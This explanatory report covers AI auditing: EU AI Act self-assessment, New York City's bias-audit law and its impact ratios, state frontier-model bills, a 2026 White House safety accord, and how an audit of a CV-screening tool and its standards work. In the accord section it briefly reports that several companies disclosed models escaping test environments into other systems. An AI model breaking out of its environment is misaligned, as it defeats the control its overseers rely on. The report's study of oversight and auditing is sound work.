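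### Should providers assess themselves?

The legislators explain why they rely so heavily on self-assessment in a passage of the Act's preamble that Holistic AI's *Recital 125* reproduces. They accept that complex and risky systems call for a procedure involving notified bodies. But they limit outside assessment beyond regulated products to biometrics, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' existing experience is in product safety and the risks are different in nature.

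The recital's reasoning seems to be that a body that can assess the safety of a lift can't necessarily assess whether a hiring tool discriminates. That was a reasonable concern in 2024, but it is about the supply of competent assessors. The recital contains no argument that companies supplying software to employers are good judges of their own products, and no explanation of why certifiers are better prepared to assess face recognition than credit scoring.

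In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue that self-certification creates an "accountability gap" and contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, especially in education, employment, migration and law enforcement. They want independent third-party audits to be mandatory and repeated over a system's life.

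They also object to how the standards are written. Large international companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write them, while civil society groups often have only observer status. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the standards. This matters particularly for biometrics, where a provider that follows the standards no longer needs an outside assessor, so the industry has a large say in the conditions under which its members may assess themselves.

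Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from mandatory audits. Jacobs and his colleagues work for a body that accredits assessors. Neither group is disinterested, though their arguments may still be right.

The best defence of the current rules is that providers who assess their own systems are still supervised. They must register most listed systems in an EU database, and authorities can demand their documentation. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authorities. Self-assessment is also cheaper, and it spares small firms from waiting for one of the few qualified assessors.

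This defence is fairly strong when a failure is easy to notice, but weak for hiring and credit. People who are wronged in those areas usually can't tell, and an authority supervising thousands of systems has little reason to examine any one system's file. The critics have the better argument about those uses. We don't yet know how much difference outside assessment would make, because no provider has yet had to assess a system under the Act by either route.

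Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to any of the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It could, for example, require a notified body to examine the documentation of CV-screening systems but leave quality management to the provider. Such a decision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, which they can extend to six.

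Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess more systems. Both conditions may take a long time to meet. Assessors have little reason to develop expertise in hiring tools while the law does not require outside assessment of them, and the official list of codes for designating notified bodies currently has none for hiring or credit. Evidence about internal control will also be scarce, because discrimination that a provider misses in its own assessment may never be discovered.

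The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The Commission must report on it nine months before the period ends, around November 2028. By then the rules will have applied to the first providers of hiring and credit systems for eleven months.

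## Where else are outside audits required or promised?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to rank job applicants must have had an outsider check the software for bias within the past year. The EU lets the maker of the same software assess it alone. The New York law was the first in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it has the longest record.

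Several American states have considered audits for the developers of frontier models, with mixed results. The federal government has relied on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

| | Trigger | What the auditor examines | How often | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
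| Local Law 144 | An employer relies heavily on software to screen people for jobs or promotions | Outcomes by sex and race | Yearly | The employer publishes the figures and may keep using the tool |
| Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, as proposed in 2025 | A company is a large developer of frontier models | Whether the developer followed its own safety protocol | At least yearly | The developer publishes the report within 90 days |
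| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A company is a large developer of frontier models | No outside audit | n/a | n/a |
| White House Accord | A company signs it | Whether the company's safety controls work | Not stated | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires outside audits, but of the largest online platforms, whether or not they use AI.

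### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must at least test for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another, whether intended or not. The law took effect in July 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out most of the detail in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

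The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a candidate. An employer needs an audit only if it uses that output in one of three ways:

- It considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

Suppose an employer picks people for promotion by combining a software score, a manager's rating and a written test. The employer needs an audit if the software score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if it swaps the weights of the software score and the manager's rating.

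The audit must be less than a year old for as long as the employer uses the tool. Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results in the jobs section of its website, and the summary must stay up for six months after the last use. Candidates who live in the city must get ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

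### Who counts as an independent auditor

An independent auditor is any person or group able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The rule excludes three kinds of auditor:

- anyone who is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool or wants to;
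- anyone who, during the audit, has a direct financial interest in one of those companies, or a material indirect one.

The ban on past involvement with the tool has no time limit. The other two bans apply only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor a week after finishing the report. An audit fee apparently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no auditor could charge for the work.

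The rule doesn't require auditors to have a licence, accreditation or any training in statistics, and it doesn't restrict who chooses them. In one of the agency's own examples, an employer asks its software vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several of its customers. The vendor, which has the most to lose from a bad result, can therefore arrange the audit itself.

### How the impact ratio works

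The central number in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to calculate impact ratios. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

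American enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. In one of the city agency's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives high scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33. Under the city's law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might well face a discrimination claim under other laws.

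The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined. The combined ratios can show gaps that don't appear in the separate ones. In the agency's example of a CV screener, women are selected almost as often as men, with a ratio of 0.979, and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84. But the tool selects only 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 215 of 412 white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789.

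That result also shows how easily the ratios for small groups can change. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still reports the group's size and selection rate. This exclusion is statistically sensible, but the smallest minorities may never learn whether a tool works against them as a result.

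Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss serious bias, because few employers interview the entire top half of their applicants. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply, with 50 of each scoring above the median but men holding the 20 highest scores. If the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview, but the audit still reports a perfect ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues say that one of the main faults of the audits they read is that the metrics don't match how employers use the tools.

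**Missing data.** Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. If the earlier example with a ratio of 0.8 also had 20 applicants of unknown sex, none of whom advanced, the true ratio for women would be 0.67 if all 20 were women and 0.96 if all 20 were men. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing data were taken into account.

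An audit normally uses records from real hiring. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records if it has never used the tool or has added its own records to the pool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so a small firm's applicants could make up very little of the data. If there aren't enough real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data and explain where they came from.

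The rule defines the calculations but leaves much of the rest to the auditor. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rule doesn't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence.

The audit also does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, read the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had helped keep the law narrow.

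### How many employers complied

Very few employers have published an audit. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked for audit reports and notices on employers' websites. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, they checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, or about 5% and 4%. (Gerchick and colleagues credit the same study with 13 distinct reports and 13 notices.)

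Some of the 95% may not have broken the law, because they may not use such software at all or may use it in a way that doesn't trigger the law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer is outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. The employer judges this for itself and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

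The audits that employers did publish look reassuring. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. A fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers published the good audits and withheld the bad ones. They cite forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools fall short of the four-fifths threshold. They also note that an employer that publishes a bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, so its lawyers may advise that ignoring the city's law is less risky. The law does create this incentive, but the suspicion that employers withheld bad audits is an inference, because nobody outside the companies has seen the unpublished ones.

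Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it wouldn't need an audit.

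The search took so long partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits. Employers posted them in different formats and on different parts of their websites, and some overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format, and both would be cheap compared with the audits.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations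 among 32 companies, where the agency had found one. The title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that the city has promised to do better.

New York's experience is better evidence about the design of its law than about compulsory AI audits in general, though some people treat it as proof that such audits don't work. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, nobody keeps a list of those that need an audit, and until recently the agency rarely caught anyone. A mandate to audit restaurants' accounts would probably fail under the same conditions. Employers would find it much harder to hide unfavourable audits if they had to file every audit with the city.

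State lawmakers have taken a different approach, proposing bills that would cover tools the city's law leaves out because a human has the most influence over the decision. The bills would also let applicants sue the employer and the companies that built and sold the software. Allowing lawsuits would give people outside the city agency a reason to look for violations. It would also make publishing an unfavorable audit riskier, so it would work best if filing audits were compulsory.

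### State laws on frontier models

A bias audit under Local Law 144 checks how a tool affects job applicants. The state bills on frontier models focus on developers, mostly on whether they keep their own safety promises. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing four of these bills as of September 2025, found that two had just dropped their audit requirements.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit from January 2030. It set qualifications for the auditors, gave them access to all the material they reasonably needed, and required a summary for the state's Attorney General within 30 days. An amendment on 2 September 2025 removed all of this. New York's RAISE Act would originally have required a yearly audit, a review of the developer's internal controls, and a certification signed by the lead auditor. A revised version removed these too, and both bills later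 became law without an audit requirement.

According to the memo, lawmakers dropped audits to help their bills pass. A law without audits is easier to put into practice and poses less risk to trade secrets. Developers were also complaining about the cost of complying with different rules in every state, and in the summer of 2025 Congress debated banning state AI laws for ten years before dropping the idea. Requiring audits would have given opponents of state laws another argument.

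The revised New York bill replaced the audit with requirements that developers publish a safety protocol, review it every year, keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties are useful because a regulator with the records and enough computing power could discover that a developer had exaggerated its test results. But unlike an auditor, who would check every year, a regulator normally starts looking after something has gone wrong.

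Bills in Illinois and Michigan kept the audit. Illinois HB 3506 would have required each covered developer to hire a "reputable" outside auditor at least once a year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its safety protocol and identify any passages too vague to check compliance against. The developer would have to give the auditor whatever materials were reasonably needed and publish the full report within 90 days of its completion. It could redact the published version if it justified the redactions, but it would have to keep an unredacted copy for five years and show it to the Attorney General on request.

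Michigan HB 4668 was nearly identical, except that it would have required the auditor to employ or contract people with expertise in corporate compliance and people with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products). The Illinois bill's term, "reputable", is a much looser test. A big accounting firm could meet it without having anyone on staff who has ever tested a frontier model.

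Under both bills, a developer that breached the audit and publication duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million. That is trivial for the largest developers, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order would probably matter more.

Both bills also let the developer write the criteria for its own audit. A company that promised very little could get a good report, while one that promised thorough testing would get a bad report if it did less than it promised. The duty to flag vague passages helps with promises like "we will take appropriate precautions", but not with promises that are clear and far too weak. Even so, this kind of audit is feasible today, and it would detect a developer that wasn't following its published policy.

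Illinois has since passed a law requiring AI developers to have an outside audit, the requirement Bramwell complained about. The law's terms may differ from those of the 2025 bill.

According to the memo, a patchwork of state rules would be less burdensome than developers claim. A developer could prepare one file for each family of models, hire one auditor a year, and use the results in both Illinois and Michigan. The same file would serve for the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which calls for evidence from outside evaluators. This argument is convincing for the Illinois and Michigan bills, which share most of their wording, but it would be weaker if twenty states each wrote their own definition of an auditor.

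The memo also describes a compromise in which developers would normally face only transparency rules, but a regulator could order an outside assessment after certain events, such as a major jump in a model's capabilities, a safety incident, or evidence that nobody can reproduce the developer's test results. This would spare most companies the expense and concentrate scarce auditors where they are most useful. But unlike with a yearly audit, the regulator would have to learn of the event, often from the developer, and then find a qualified auditor at short notice.

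### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord of 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in the preceding months in which their models got out of test environments and into other systems.

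Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
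3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Having the auditor report to a board committee is sensible, because managers could more easily ignore criticism of their work if the report went only to them. The accord also directs the auditor to questions it can realistically answer, such as whether an alarm goes off when a model tries to reach the open internet.

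But the commitment is voluntary, or in Trump's words "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan notes that the companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by then.

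The December announcement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord, which calls for an outsider to assess whether the company's controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting, but if companies take it literally, the outside firm could end up running part of the monitoring it is supposed to check.

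### What the accord leaves undefined

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report.

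Despite its faults, Local Law 144 would disqualify an auditor who had helped develop the hiring tool being audited. None of the accord's four layers would bar someone who had helped develop a frontier model from auditing it.

Under the phrase "auditor or evaluator", a company could also hire someone who only runs tests and reports the scores. The four layers include no schedule for repeating the assessment and no requirement to publish the result. The auditor reports to the board committee, so customers and the public may learn only that an assessment took place.

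Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, an independent check on the quality of assessments, and reports that list what the assessor left out. She adds that the process has to be affordable for smaller developers.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and stricter rules about who may do the work would probably bring it customers. Another critic, Patrick Sullivan, is a vice president at A-LIGN, which also sells audits. His Federal News Network article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), is open about the commercial interest. According to its summary, a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

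Their interest is a reason for caution about the remedy, since rules that an established audit firm likes may shut out a university laboratory or a small non-profit with better technical skills. Still, anyone can confirm the gap by reading the four layers. A company could currently meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with almost any outside firm.

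## How is an AI audit carried out, and against which standards?

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The vendor built it on a language model that it rents from a frontier developer. EU law treats the tool as high-risk but lets the vendor assess it without a third party. One customer, a supermarket chain, wants an outside opinion before it renews its contract, and the vendor agrees to an audit.

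AI audits have no single accepted procedure. Brundage and colleagues describe a workflow for auditing frontier developers that borrows from older industries, and most of it also suits audits of a CV screener. The auditor agrees on a scope, obtains access, tests the evidence, shows the company a draft, issues a report, and comes back when something important changes.

### Agreeing on the scope

The vendor claims on its website that the tool "finds the best people, without bias". An auditor can't check this until someone decides what "best" and "bias" mean.

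The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, publishes guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It tells them to decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and then make sure the test measures it. One of its examples is a tool that screens job applicants. An employer that fears missing strong applicants cares most about recall, the share of suitable applicants that the tool passes on. An employer with too many applications may care more about precision, the share of those passed on who are suitable. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the tool passes on 300 people of whom 180 are suitable, its recall is 90% (180 of 200), which the vendor will probably advertise, and its precision is 60% (180 of 300).

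The contract can then list the criteria, which might include a minimum recall, a maximum gap between men and women, the AI Act's requirements on data and human oversight, and the vendor's promises. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. They also want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. An auditor can do both by reporting unexpected findings separately from the planned tests.

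The scope must also specify which version of the product the auditor will examine. The vendor may sell a standard version, a cheaper one and one customised for the supermarket. Auditing the version that behaves best and treating it as typical is a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The supermarket should insist on an audit of the version it uses, with its own job descriptions and cutoff score.

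Money and time will limit the list. France's AI evaluation institute suggests asking which results would change somebody's decision, and starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute. Here the decision is whether to renew the contract, so a test of how well the tool reads Portuguese CVs can probably wait.

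### What the auditor gets to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three degrees of access to a model:

- **Black-box access.** The auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. It could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores.
- **Grey-box access.** The auditor also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible answer. This might show that a woman's name makes a high score less likely, even when the final scores come out the same.
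- **White-box access.** The auditor can examine everything, including the model's weights, and can retrain the model to see what it does under different conditions.

Deeper access makes an auditor less likely to miss a problem. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can also prevent false alarms, because an evaluator who knows more about a model can design better tests and interpret odd results.

Auditors need organisational access, meaning test logs, minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff, to learn things that even full access to the model would not show. These include whether the vendor ran its bias test six times and reported the best result, and whether a manager overruled an engineer who wanted to delay the launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that such information also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's other documents. For example, a safety report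 is less convincing if its writer's bonus depended on the release date.

The vendor can give an auditor its own records but not the weights of the model it rents. More generally, NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for an international standard on AI testing, says that a model's developer understands the model but often can't see how customers use it, while customers know how they use it but lack technical insight. The CV screener's auditor will therefore usually have black-box access to the model and much deeper access to the vendor's prompts, filters and procedures. That is enough to measure a gap in scores between men and women, but may not be enough to explain it.

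Auditors also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, a team can run its existing tests, but it can hardly design new ones or find out why a result looks wrong.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise get a better report by hiding the worst evidence.

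### Testing the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes checks on a developer's own tests from new tests that the assessor designs. A good audit of the CV screener would include both.

The auditor might start by rerunning the vendor's test with the same CVs, prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as results that depend heavily on small changes in a prompt. But an exact rerun needs a near-identical version of the model and complete records of the original test. Even then, a language model's answers can vary.

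A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test's design. If all the vendor's test CVs came from software engineers, the auditor could reproduce the 90% recall and still learn little about how well the system works for supermarket job applicants. Reviewing the design would catch this problem, but not a bug in the code that calculated the 90%.

The auditor should then check whether the evidence supports the vendor's conclusion. For example, a vendor that found no gap between men and women can't justify the words "without bias" if nobody tested for age or disability.

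The auditor needs to run its own tests on CVs that were not in the model's training data, since a model trained on a test's contents may do better on the test than in real use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep an auditor's test material or train on it without consent. An auditor can also add distinctive text to the material so that it can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

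Small tests give imprecise answers. If the tool selects 180 of 200 suitable applicants, the measured recall is 90%, but the usual 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the auditor could not justify certifying a recall of "at least 90%". In AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI testing, NIST proposes a method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates it with 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks.

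Suppose the tool also writes a paragraph explaining each score. 10,000 explanations are too many to read by hand, so the auditor may have another language model grade them. The International Network's guidance says to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a machine can easily check whether an explanation mentions the applicant's experience, but it may be much worse at judging whether the explanation is fair.

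The auditor still has to find out how recruiters use the tool. If they never open a CV with a score below 60, a small error near that threshold can keep an applicant from getting an interview. NIST distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use, so a tool for hiring cashiers can pass verification and still fail validation.

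### The draft report and the company's reply

If the auditor finds that the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, and that this mostly affects women, it shows the vendor a draft of its findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions.

If the vendor shows that the auditor tested an old setting, the auditor should run the test again. The vendor might instead argue that people with career gaps make worse employees. This disputes the finding but doesn't correct a factual error, so the auditor can include it in the report with an answer. If the two sides still disagree, they can go to arbitration, provided it doesn't delay the whole audit.

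Companies may also fix problems before the report comes out. This is good for applicants, but the report should still record what the auditor originally found. Otherwise, a vendor that fixes only what auditors catch would look the same as one that had nothing to fix.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to contain these four things:

1. the scope, including anything the auditor left out and why;
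2. the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the conclusions can bear;
3. the conclusions, with any reservations;
4. the reasoning behind them.

The company's board would get the full report, and outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. A report on a CV screener contains little dangerous information, so its redactions should mostly protect applicants' privacy and any test questions the auditor wants to reuse.

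### When a conclusion lapses

Suppose a vendor's tool runs on a frontier developer's language model, and three months after the audit the developer replaces that model with a newer one. The tool may now score people differently even though the vendor hasn't changed its own code, and the audit no longer describes the product on sale. Changes to prompts, filters or connected databases can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift".

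An audit's conclusion can also go out of date when the world changes. If applicants start using AI to polish their CVs, phrases that once distinguished good candidates may appear in nearly every application. NIST's outline treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time, for reasons like this.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. They also propose checking more often what changes faster. The auditor of the CV screener might review the vendor's complaints procedure once a year, retest the tool whenever the underlying model changes, and have software run a fixed set of CVs through it every week.

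There is no consensus yet on which changes to an AI system are big enough to cancel its audit result, and the threshold is hard to set. Vendors would have a reason to stop improving the tool, or to stop reporting their edits, if every small edit cancelled the result. But if only a new model did, many small edits could add up to a different product that still carried the old result.

Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system. An audit contract can set a stricter and more precise threshold, such as requiring a new audit if more than 2% of the CVs in the weekly set move by more than five points.

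### Standards for the company being audited

Companies often cite a management standard as evidence that their AI is sound. These standards cover how a company organises its work, and an auditor can use them as criteria for that part of the audit.

**ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside body can certify a company against it, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers.

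A certificate shows that the certifier found a working management system within the stated scope. If the CV vendor has one, it probably has someone responsible for bias testing and a procedure for complaints. But the standard sets no minimum recall and no maximum gap between men and women, and a certifier can award the certificate without running any CVs through the tool. Such certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, and the vendor might replace its model several times in that period.

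The European standards bodies have published EN 18286, their first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk AI. The word "quality" in the standard's title is a little misleading because it means compliance here, as adamleonsmith noted of the draft in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

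On 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced that the standard's reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that follows the standard can therefore be presumed to meet the Article 17 duties it covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption.

CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, with further standards to support the Act covering risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among other matters. Until these exist, a company can have an officially recognised way to organise its testing but no officially recognised account of what the tests should cover. A maker of face recognition systems can't avoid a notified body by following EN 18286 alone, because the standard covers only part of what the Act requires.

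How these standards are developed is also under scrutiny. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the matter with the Commission in November.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, so a vendor that calls its tool "NIST-compliant" is giving its own opinion unless an auditor has checked specific practices.

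The framework is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes on its opening page. It isn't clear how this will affect the passages on harmful bias, which matter most for a CV screener. An auditor who uses the framework should say which version they used.

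### Standards for the auditor's work

A second group of standards concerns how an auditor gathers evidence and reports on it.

Accountants use the international standard **ISAE 3000** when they give assurance on something other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. The standard isn't specific to AI. It requires suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written conclusion, but doesn't specify which criteria to use. Its revised version has applied since December 2015.

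The standard allows two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for instance that the vendor followed its testing policy in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the vendor had not. Customers can easily mistake a limited assurance report for a positive opinion.

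As with the audits proposed in Illinois and Michigan, an audit is easy to pass if its criteria are weak. If a vendor's policy requires one bias test a year on 50 CVs, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the vendor followed it.

**SOC 2** is an American type of report on how a service company protects its customers' data and systems, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

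SOC 2 reports are well established, and a supermarket about to send thousands of CVs to a vendor should want one. A clean report is good evidence that the vendor controls who can open those CVs, but not that the tool scores them fairly.

**Guidance on model evaluation** is the newest material and the closest to actual testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. The International Network built on that draft and finished its own guidance in July. In late November, NIST opened another draft for comment until 22 February, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This draft concerns uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something.

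All of this guidance is voluntary, and the International Network's version is deliberately narrow. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out how to build new tests, interpret results, attack a model's safeguards, and test agents that act on their own. It also leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, although bias in a CV screener is largely a tendency of this kind. AISI says the network will address agents next.

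An evaluator who follows the guidance has probably run a sound test, but the model may still have done badly on it. A statement that a test "followed international best practice" therefore doesn't show how the model performed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, since a three-week test and a two-year investigation might both report "we found no serious problems". They designed the levels for audits of frontier developers, such as the company whose model the CV vendor rents. The costs are their own rough estimates.

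| | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2: moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; internal safety documents, test logs and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Several months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
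| AAL-3: high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4: very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

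At AAL-1, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An assessment at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents, but not a model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

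At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and compares what staff do with what the policy requires. This can catch carelessness and selective reporting.

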